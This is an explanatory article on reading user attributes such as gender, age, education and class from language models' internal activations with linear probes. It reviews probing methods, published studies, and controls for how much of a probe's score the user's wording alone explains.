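# What can be read about the user and the context from a language model's internal activations

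## What is the residual stream, and what does it mean to read something from it?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. As it processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them. Researchers have trained classifiers on these activations since at least 2017. At first they looked for grammatical properties, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. Later work looked for facts about the user (gender, age, income, mood, expertise) and the situation, such as whether a conversation is real use or a test. A model's internal representation of the user is called a user model.

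A chatbot may tailor its advice to an assumption about the user that it never states in its replies, and its activations are one of the few places where that assumption could be detected. Reading activations could also reveal things that users never chose to share.

### From text to vectors

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that gives each possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The system picks a word, appends it, and predicts again from the longer text. A chatbot generates its reply the same way, by continuing the text of the user's message.

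Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is 27 tokens. The prompt is all the tokens the model receives: the operator's standing instructions, any stored notes about the user from earlier chats, and the conversation itself.

Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a large table, the embedding matrix. The model starts by looking up the row for each token of the prompt and encoding the token's position. This gives one vector (an ordered list of numbers) per token. The original transformer of 2017 used 512 numbers per vector, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS uses 2,880. The model looks up the same row for "nurse" whether the user is a nurse, is married to one or needs one.

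### How the vectors change on their way up

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put the usual number at 12 to 96, with more in some recent models. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each part adds its output to the vector that came in. Leaving out a rescaling step before each part, the update at one token position is

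h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

The running vector h is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of the stream at any layer as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. For reading information about the user, the relevant activation is this vector at one layer and one token position.

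At each position, attention computes a similarity score with that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to add up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the position of "it" draws most heavily on "chicken" and "road". Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately.

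Suppose a message opens with "I'm six months pregnant" and ends, several sentences later, with a question mark. The vector at the question mark starts out as the embedding of a question mark. If anything about the pregnancy can be read from that vector in a middle layer, attention has moved it there. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, because the model gives later tokens a weight of zero. A vector therefore depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the end of a message is the natural place to look for anything the message as a whole conveys.

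The individual numbers in the stream mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect one particular entry to represent gender. Many signals also have to share the same entries. By their count, halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. On his blog Made of Bugs, Nelson Elhage likens the stream to an "opaque data structure" because it contains many features that nobody can look up directly.

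Some models of 2026 combine layer outputs differently. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi Team in which each layer receives a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. The model computes the weights for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with a variant that uses fewer resources by keeping running sums within blocks of eight layers and mixing the blocks. Each layer still receives one vector per position, so the methods below should still work, but "the residual stream at layer 20" no longer refers to a single running total, so experimenters have to state which vector they recorded.

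### The linear probe

The standard tool for reading a property from an activation is the linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the activation has only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe for "the user is a woman" has weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) and constant b = 0.2. Multiplying each entry by its weight gives 2, −0.5 and −1. Adding these to b gives 0.7, and the probability is σ(0.7), or about 67%. If the third entry were 1.5, the sum would be −1.3 and the probability about 21%. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. For a property with more than two values, such as age bracket, the probe has one set of weights per value.

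One argument for using such a simple classifier is that the model's own layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the stream's entries, so later layers could pick out any property that a linear probe can. Another is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every concept present has its own vector and that the activation is the sum of these vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026) write this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*.

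Zhang and McCoy think the plain version of the hypothesis is too weak because a sum ignores order. The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum. Likewise, the sum of "user", "neighbour", "rich" and "poor" is the same for a poor user with a rich neighbour as for a rich user with a poor one. Their alternative ties each item to a role before summing, roughly "poor, as said of the user". Linear probes still work under this alternative, because a weighted sum can extract what fills a given role. For simple sentences about who does what to whom, they built probes directly from this structure instead of training them in the usual way, and these performed about as well as trained probes.

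Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They argue that to estimate how much information an activation carries, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates the amount. That is right for their question, but a linear probe is more informative about what the rest of the network could easily pick up. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that simple probes may reveal how the information is structured for whatever processes it next.

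### Training and scoring a probe

The weights come from labelled examples. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) used a fairly typical method in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They wrote 2,500 messages in which a fictional user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor). Each message also mentions somebody with different attributes, so that the presence of a word like "rich" would not be enough to classify the user. They added 500 factual and programming questions that disclose none of these attributes, and translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages. They then ran the messages through four open models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each message in every layer. For each attribute and layer, they fitted a probe by logistic regression, which searches for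 the w and b that make the correct labels most probable.

GPT-OSS supplies 2,880 entries per activation, so with about 3,000 messages a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, even random ones, and its score on the training messages would be worthless. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore penalised large weights and used five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, with each part serving once as the test set. They chose the layer the same way, picking layer 20 of 40 in the French model Magistral and layer 33 of 40 in the Chinese model Qwen3 14B. Reporting the best of 40 layers on the same folds used to select it slightly inflates the probe's score.

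Testing a probe on held-out messages that follow the training templates shows little more than whether it recognizes those templates. The two researchers also tested their probes on messages that only imply the attribute, with phrases such as "as a husband", and on deliberately awkward messages, including one in which a pregnant user describes a man giving up his seat. They report that performance stayed high.

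Accuracy, the most common score, is the share of test cases that the probe labels correctly, usually counting p above 0.5 as a yes. It is misleading when one answer dominates. If 90% of the users in a dataset are men, a probe that always outputs "man" is 90% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a probe for whether the user is a woman gives three women 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two men 0.55 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Accuracy at the 0.5 cut-off is 60%, because one woman scores below 0.5 and one man scores above it.

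When a property is rare, most of the users a probe flags can be flagged wrongly, even if the probe has a good AUROC. Suppose 1 user in 100 has the property, and the chosen cut-off flags 90% of those users and 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the probe then flags 90 correctly and 990 wrongly.

### Four things "the model knows" can mean

When people describe results of this kind with sentences like "the model knows the user is a woman", they could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

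- The text gives it away. The user wrote "as a mother", or signed with a name that mostly women have. Reading the prompt settles this.
- A classifier can decode it. A probe trained on other conversations labels this user's activations correctly, and does so across many users more often than chance allows.
- The model's answers assume it. When a follow-up question calls for a guess or a suggestion, the output is one that fits a woman. The attribute that such answers show the model to be assuming is its revealed belief.
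- The answers depend on the internal signal. If an experimenter changes that signal and leaves the prompt alone, the answers change, which is what steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) tests.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study involves all four, and shows how easily they can be confused. When the stored notes about the user contained only a first name and the prompt asked for a sport, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names. The suggestions therefore reflect some assumption about the user. But the model may well have learned a direct link between the name Molly and dance classes from its training text, so the suggestions alone don't show that it represents the user's gender. The gender steering they report was on a different task, guessing the user's first name.

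The gap is wider with GPT-5. The model declined more than 98% of requests for career advice that stated the user's gender ("as a man" or "as a woman"). It did answer when the prompt mentioned only the user's sport, and its advice leaned towards jobs stereotypically held by the gender associated with that sport. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe this as GPT-5 implicitly encoding gender. But they had no access to its activations and ran their probes only on the four open models, so their evidence about GPT-5 comes from its answers.

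A probe can also decode a property that has no effect on what the model does. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that a model can only use a property that its activations encode, but that the encoding a probe finds may be spurious rather than one the model uses. If a strong enough probe fails to find a property, that is some evidence that the model doesn't use it, but a successful probe doesn't settle whether it does.

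### What activations can and cannot add

A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any of these readings can contain. In words, computing on a message cannot add information about anything outside the message. A language model with fixed weights computes its activations from the prompt, so they cannot hold more information about the user than the prompt does:

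I(user; activations) ≤ I(user; prompt)

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much seeing one thing reduces an ideal guesser's uncertainty about another. Pimentel and colleagues proved that the two sides are equal for BERT, an older Google model, so the full set of vectors for a sentence holds exactly as much information as the sentence itself. Their proof assumes that no two contexts produce the same vector, and it ignores rounding of the numbers.

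This definition assumes an ideal guesser who already knows every relevant statistic. The surname Washington, for example, is evidence about race only to someone who has some idea of who has that name. Models learn such associations from their training text, but a human reader may not know them, so a readout can look like an inference from nothing even though, in the theorem's sense, the information was already in the prompt.

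The model can put information into a form that makes it easier to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family of predictors that an observer may use, such as all linear ones, and measure how much better the best of them predicts with the data than without it. Computation can increase this kind of information. Their example is an encrypted message, which holds as much Shannon information as its plain text, though almost none of it is usable until somebody decrypts it.

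A smaller example shows what this means for a linear probe. Ana and Ben each have an account and sometimes borrow the other's. Each message has two features: whether it comes from Ana's account, and whether the writer mentions borrowing. The writer is Ana if exactly one of these is true. The two features together determine who is writing, but when all four combinations are equally common, the best logistic regression can do with them is assign a probability of 0.5 to every message. If one feed-forward block first computes whether the features differ, a probe with a single large weight on the result gets every case right.

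The information a probe can read at one token can grow across a model's layers. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that either agreed or clashed with what the model had memorised, and trained probes at the last token to distinguish the two cases. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to climb around the 8th, and peaked at about 90% at the 14th. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the stream contains no information about the conflict early on, which is true of the position they probed. But the prompt was the same at every layer, and the layers gathered its contents at the last token and turned them into something a weighted sum could pick up.

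How much a model adds in this way varies a lot by property. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that BERT's vectors are in practice much more useful than the raw sentence, despite holding the same information. But when Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context, BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Results like these are the reason to compare a probe's score with a floor, the score a classifier gets from simple features of the text alone.

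The inequality applies to facts about the user. If a message carries no cue to the writer's gender, no probe on any layer of any model can identify it more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. Predicting what the model will assume about the user is a different task, because that also depends on the model's weights, and someone who has only the text may predict it poorly.

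## What do probes find about a user's age, gender, education and income?

Researchers were reading personal attributes from activations before chatbots came into wide use. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) studied RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of language models that turn text into vectors but don't hold conversations. The texts were product reviews on Trustpilot, whose writers had given their own age and gender, and posts on Facebook, Reddit and the fitness site Fitocracy. Lauscher and colleagues averaged the activations over each text and trained a small neural network, slightly more flexible than a linear probe, to predict the writer's gender. For the reviews, they also predicted whether the writer was under 35 or over 45.

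Lauscher and colleagues scored the results by F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right. Guessing between two equally common groups gives about 50 out of 100. With the large version of RoBERTa, the classifier scored 81 on gender for Facebook posts by public figures but only 57 for posts by members of the US Congress. The researchers suggest that formal writing reflects its author's gender less. Increasing the training text from 1 billion to 30 billion words raised the average score by 8.6 points, more than the three previous tenfold increases combined.

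### Role-played users

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied chatbot users rather than writers of texts. They wanted to read the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, but found no suitable collection of chats with labelled users. So they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an invented user. For example, the prompt for a male user specified a man and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." GPT-4 then guessed the attribute from each conversation, to check that the invented users came across as intended.

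| Attribute | Values | Conversations | GPT-4 agreed with the label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | child (under 13), adolescent (13–17), adult (18–64), older adult (over 64) | 4,000 | 88% | 0.98 |
| Gender | male, female | 2,400 | 93% | 0.94 |
| Education | some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | not reported | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 95% | 0.97 |

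To read an attribute, Chen and colleagues appended the start of a chatbot reply, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the residual stream at its last token. The model is about to name the attribute at that point, so any information it has about the attribute should be available there. They trained a separate linear probe for each value (for example, child against everyone else) on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest. The table gives accuracies for the best layer. A second set of probes, meant for steering, used the end of the user's message instead and scored 0.91 to 0.96, so the appended sentence helps a little on these conversations but isn't essential.

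Accuracy was generally higher in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes do more than pick up the raw text. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the text predicts the labels almost as well as the probes do.

The probes' accuracy was high partly because the instructions told the generating models to leave cues. For age, the probes matched the assigned label on 98% of test conversations, while GPT-4, a much stronger model reading the full text, matched it on 88%. Most of GPT-4's disagreements with the label were over whether the user was a child or an adolescent. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled conversations from the same two generators, so they could also learn how those generators write a ten-year-old as opposed to a fourteen-year-old, which may differ from how real children write.

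Asking the chatbot outright worked much less well than probing its activations. When a user message asked for the user's gender, Llama-2-Chat mostly declined to guess, and its answers were right only 10% of the time. Starting the reply for it, with a sentence like the one used for the probes, raised accuracy to 86% for gender, but only to 60% for age. In one case where the model declined to guess, Chen and colleagues found that the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with a noncommittal answer.

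### Names, jobs and tastes

A role-played conversation mixes many cues, so a high score on it doesn't show which ones the probe responds to. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested cues separately. They trained their probes on messages that state the user's gender, race and class outright. On such messages, AUROC was at least 0.99 for the three larger models (Magistral, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS) and 0.92 for the small OLMo2-1B. It declined only slightly when the conversation continued for several turns after the disclosure. High scores are unsurprising here because the messages contain the answers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also applied the same probes, without retraining, to messages that state none of the three attributes, which is a more informative test.

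They started with the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common surnames among Black and among White Americans, taken from US Census records. They wrote 25 short messages using each name, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". Probes on Magistral had an AUROC of 0.989 for the gender that the Census associates with the first name, and 0.984 for the race associated with the surname. Results were similar for the other models.

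Probes don't always read a name so accurately. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with a particular name. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, a probe identified the gender associated with the name only 72% of the time at its best layer. The probe received activations averaged over the whole prompt, so one name near the end was a small part of its input, whereas Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's messages contained little except the name. People also ask for letters on behalf of others, so a sign-off is weaker evidence about the user than an introduction.

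In the same study, GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One used hedges, tag questions and "we", which earlier research found more often in women's writing, and the other left them out. A probe distinguished the two styles with 98.8% accuracy. Many men also hedge, so this figure doesn't show how accurately the probe can identify a user's gender.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested the probes on 50 jobs from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each job, they wrote 25 messages in which the user mentions having it, then compared the probe's gender reading with the share of workers in that job who are women. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The class reading followed average hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral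 and 0.40 for Qwen. The class probes were trained only on users who called themselves rich or poor, a distinction that is cruder than hourly wage and partly different from it.

There are no such official statistics for tastes and possessions, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used an older survey in which 398 Americans placed 59 items on scales of gender, race and class. They took pairs of items that the respondents clearly distinguished and checked whether the probe put them in the same order. For GPT-OSS, the probe's order matched the respondents' on about 80% of pairs for gender and race and 68% for class, compared with 50% for guessing. On the gender scale, it ordered foods from beer at the male end, through hamburger and steak, to salad at the female end. On the class scale, it ordered clothes no better than chance and ranked an SUV as a richer person's vehicle than a limousine. Some categories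 have only six or seven items, so a few reversed pairs can change their percentages a lot.

These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled passages that mention someone doing a given job or sport and used GPT-5 to label the person's gender. The share of women in those passages correlated with OLMo's gender reading at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the passages caused the associations. Testing that would require training a model on altered text.

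They also steered the models along each probe's direction, at varying strengths, and asked for guesses about the user. Steering harder along the race direction shifted guesses about the parents' country of origin from Nigeria to France, and steering the other way reversed the shift. The gender direction shifted guesses between the names Luna and Max, and the class direction between the South Bronx and Manhattan. The directions evidently affect the models' guesses about the user when a prompt requires one. For ordinary advice, the only evidence is the models' answers.

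For career advice, the models were asked to choose between two jobs for the user, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, across 200 pairs. GPT-5 refused nearly all such questions when the user stated a gender. When the system prompt instead listed a sport associated with men, it chose the male-stereotyped job 82.7% of the time. For sports associated with women, the paper reports a figure of 62.5% but defines it inconsistently. According to the main text, it is again the share of male-stereotyped jobs, which makes the gap 20 points. According to a figure caption, it is the share of choices that fit the stereotype, which would mean GPT-5 chose the male-stereotyped job only 37.5% of the time, a gap of 45 points.

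GPT-5 leaned towards the stereotype on either interpretation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also conclude that a sport has as strong an effect as a stated gender, but the percentages they quote come from different models (68.1% for GPT-5 given a sport and 61.8% for GPT-OSS given a gender). GPT-5's refusals ruled out a comparison within that model.

### When a stereotype outweighs a statement

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticise the role-played conversations for conveying the user's attributes mostly through stereotypes that the generating model supplied. A probe trained on these conversations can't isolate the effect of a stereotype, because the stereotypes are already in its training labels. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their own probes only on introductions in which the user either states an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or states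 none, and they added a "no information" class for the second kind. They placed Chen and colleagues' sentence after each introduction.

They did this for three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In all three, accuracy reached 100% within the first half of the layers, as one would expect on short templates that contain the answer.

The main experiment used 14,000 templated conversations. After the introduction, the user asked for advice six times, each time mentioning a food, drink, hobby or character trait. Some of these items were neutral, such as bread. Others were stereotypes that the researchers collected from earlier studies, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. When the user had stated no race, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the rates were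 0% and 24.6%.

A stated identity didn't always prevent this. When users introduced themselves as white and then mentioned items associated with another race, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The same happened when users introduced themselves as non-binary and then mentioned stereotypically male or female interests. Llama was more stable, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where stereotyped items clashed with the user's stated gender. Without clashing items, Llama's probe stayed more than 90% accurate over all six rounds, while OLMo's accuracy on age fell to 67%.

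Some of these readings may come from the probe more than from the model. By the end of neutral conversations in which the user had given no age, the probes for Llama and Gemma tended to classify the user as a child, though nothing in the text supported this. The probes had been trained on one-line introductions but were applied here to the end of a long exchange about bread and films. A probe assigns a class even to unfamiliar input, and the result partly reflects where training happened to put the boundary between classes. The jump from 7.4% to 98.8% is too large to dismiss as an artifact of the probe, but small shifts deserve more caution.

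Much smaller cues can also change a probe's reading. In August 2026 an informal replication fitted probes like Chen and colleagues' to Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on 48 neutral messages about everyday topics, changing one feature at a time to produce 520 pairs. Adding a single emoji changed the gender reading in 15% of the relevant cases, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the education reading, and typos tended to lower it. Luxury wording such as "five-star" changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget wording such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. British spelling had almost no effect on any reading. Three larger models, each with its own probes, responded in much the same way, though the size of the effects varied.

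For a neutral question, the gender probe in that replication gave a 0.94 probability that the user was male. This corresponds to a score of 2.75 before the score is converted to a probability. The phrase "dad of three" raised the score by another 2.75, for a probability of 0.996. "Mum of three" lowered it by the same amount, to zero, so the probe gave a user who had just described herself as a mother a 0.5 probability of being male.

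The probe's male score for a neutral question depends partly on its constant b, which training fitted to conversations full of gender cues, unlike the neutral question. The score therefore doesn't establish that the model assumes users are men unless told otherwise. The probe scored "My husband and I" as slightly more male (0.97) than the neutral question. It may respond partly to any male word, whoever it refers to, though a difference this small between single phrases could also be noise.

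### Real users

Probes trained on invented users have had some success with real people. Chen and colleagues took 3,044 Reddit users whose gender other researchers had labelled from the tags displayed beside their usernames. They gave Llama-2-Chat five comments by each user and applied the gender probe without retraining. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on men and on women, was 0.85. The probes that read the end of the message, without the appended sentence, scored 0.70. The two kinds had been about equally accurate on the role-played conversations, so where the probe reads matters more on unfamiliar text.

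They also tried the probes on 19 volunteers who chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed the readings. After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All 19 volunteers had university degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have scored 86%, assuming that the two participants over 35 were under 65. Averaged over all turns, the probes' accuracy was 70% for the men and 59% for the women.

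The largest test on real conversations gave much weaker results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of conversations between language models and people who reported their own attributes. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The second collection was a subset of the Community Alignment Dataset, with 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 participants in India and the United States. They trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B directly on these conversations. They kept each participant's conversations together when splitting the data, so that a probe couldn't score well by identifying writers from its training data.

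The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages over all groups so that rare groups count as much as common ones. With all groups included, the best probes reached about 0.4. With only two groups of equal size, such as users aged 18 to 24 and those over 55, the best reached about 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Most probes beat guessing in some of the later layers. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

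The gap probably exists because nobody told these users to make their gender or age apparent. They rarely stated such things, and in three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations, researchers had written even the opening question in advance. PRISM participants chose their own topics, though the organisers steered many of them towards values or controversial subjects. A conversation about how to reach the Uffizi Gallery, for example, may contain little information about the user.

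A test with a stronger model supports this explanation. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, and asked it to pick the user's attributes from a list. Gender and English proficiency were the only two of seven attributes on which it did better than always choosing the most common group, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or older. But they ran Kimi with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these results don't show the most that could be extracted from the text.

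The method of reading may also explain some of the gap. Neplenbroek and colleagues read the last token of the conversation and don't report appending a sentence about the user. Chen and colleagues' probes did considerably worse on Reddit comments without that sentence. Running both kinds of probe on the same real conversations would show how much of the difference comes from the users and how much from the reading position. So far, the scores on real chats are middling, like those *SocioProbe* found for real reviews and posts, and well below those for role-played users.

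### What the labels leave out

The categories in these experiments are narrow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti use only two genders, two races and two classes, so their race probe places an Asian user between Black and White. Chen and colleagues began with a non-binary category but dropped it because both the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Their separate male and female probes can both give low scores for the same user, but they had no non-binary users to check this on. Neplenbroek and colleagues included non-binary users in the templated conversations but found no stereotyped items to test for that group.

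The stereotypes are mostly American. The names come from the US Census, the wages from a US government agency, and the tastes from a survey of Americans. The French model Magistral and the Chinese model Qwen reproduced many of these associations, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to shared English training text. Translating some of the training messages didn't change the categories. Their data can't show whether Magistral also picks up the surnames and tastes that signal class in France, or whether Qwen picks up those that signal it in China.

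Income has the weakest evidence of the four attributes, because none of these experiments compared a reading of a user's class with a real user's income. The "upper class" users are role-played, the "rich" users come from templates, and Chen and colleagues didn't ask their 19 volunteers about socioeconomic status. PRISM and Community Alignment record education, and PRISM also records employment, but the probing study has no income label.

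## How much of a probe's score is already in the user's words?

In Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations, the best gender probe was right 94% of the time. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences gets 92%.

An invented user written as a woman may mention "my husband" or a bridesmaid's dress. The model has to process those words to answer, so its activations contain traces of them whether or not it has inferred the user's gender. A probe that detects either these traces or a representation of the user's gender will score well, so we can't tell from the 0.94 score which one it detected.

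Researchers who probed for grammar faced a related problem years earlier. They worried mainly that the classifier was learning the grammar itself and that they were wrongly crediting the model. Their safeguards are still in use, but most address that error and don't test whether the answer can be predicted from the wording alone.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an older language model built on a recurrent network instead of a transformer. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and gave all its occurrences that tag, so "cat" might be a preposition throughout. ELMo can't have learned these tags. A probe that gets them right must have recognised the word and memorised its tag. They called this a control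 task, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's main advantage was in memorising the random tags, which is a good argument for linear probes. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

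Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table with no trained weights can solve the control task, because each word always has the same tag, whereas real words are often ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem, reporting that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is present, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

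Random labels are even less helpful for user attributes. Hewitt and Liang's test works because the words in the test set also occur in the training set, but whole conversations don't recur. If researchers shuffle the gender labels among the training conversations, no classifier can learn anything useful about new ones, so accuracy falls to chance whatever the probe's original score was based on. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), shuffling did bring the probes close to chance, but it would have done the same to a word-count classifier. That study also ran a word-count classifier as a separate control, and for three models the probes beat it in most layers. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which overstates what selectivity shows when the labels belong to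 whole conversations.

### Untrained networks and short codes

Another check is to probe an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained classifiers on the activations of a recurrent network with random weights. Their best trained model scored only 3 points higher than this network on parts of speech and 8 points higher on a finer set of grammatical categories. With 1% of the labelled data, the untrained network did worse than every trained model, and even worse than giving each word its most common tag.

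Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers, given plenty of data, were identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which tag. They tested this by training classifiers to name a nearby word, and the untrained network's activations worked better for this than those of any trained model. *No Training Required* (2019) likewise reports surprisingly good results from random sentence encoders built on ready-made word vectors.

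An untrained network hasn't learned what a name or a hobby suggests about a person. If a probe does as well on its activations as on the trained model's, training added nothing to the probe's score. If the probe does better on the trained model, training helped, but it may only have made the revealing words easier to detect in the activations.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work for its score. They imagine that Alice has the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, she sends a small first batch in full. Both of them train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe assigns probability p costs

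−log₂ p bits

With two equally common labels, sending each label takes 1 bit if the probe only guesses. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending it takes 0.15 bits, and at 0.1 it takes 3.3 bits. The probe is retrained on all the labels sent so far, and this repeats until every label has been sent. The total number of bits is low only if the probe becomes accurate after few examples.

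On ELMo's context-free word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, so accuracy alone makes the random tags look better represented. But sending the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Counting bits also separates trained from untrained networks more sharply than accuracy does. In other experiments, a probe on the untrained version of ELMo's first contextual layer scored only 2 points lower on parts of speech than a probe on the trained version, but needed about 50% more bits.

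Measuring code length detects memorisation very well, but telltale wording still produces a short code. If every role-played child mentions homework, a probe can learn that from a handful of conversations, and the remaining labels then take almost no bits to send.

### Adding the activations to a baseline

Conditional probing comes closer to the question about wording. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with the activation h:

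gain = score(B and h) − score(B)

Comparing a probe on h with a separate probe on B can mislead. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for words in an unusual role, such as "table" as a verb. A probe on that layer would score worse than one on plain word vectors, because unusual uses are rare, even though the layer holds the information the word vectors lack. Using context-free word vectors as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues found that this extra information lasted into much deeper layers of RoBERTa than the separate comparison had suggested.

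For user attributes, B could be a description of the conversation's wording, and the gain would then measure what the activations add to that description. The method doesn't show how large the gain could have been, so a gain of two points may be all that was left to gain or only a small part of it.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, supplied a scale in October 2026 in *How High Is 0.6?*. The experimenter first chooses a simple description of the input, such as its word counts. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from this description, the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the difference. The probe's score then becomes

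U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does only as well as the simple description, and a U of 1 means it does as well as the full input allows. A negative U means the probe does worse than the simple description.

For a numerical property T, Garg measures scores by R², the share of the variation in T that a prediction accounts for. With O for the simple description, the floor is

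floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

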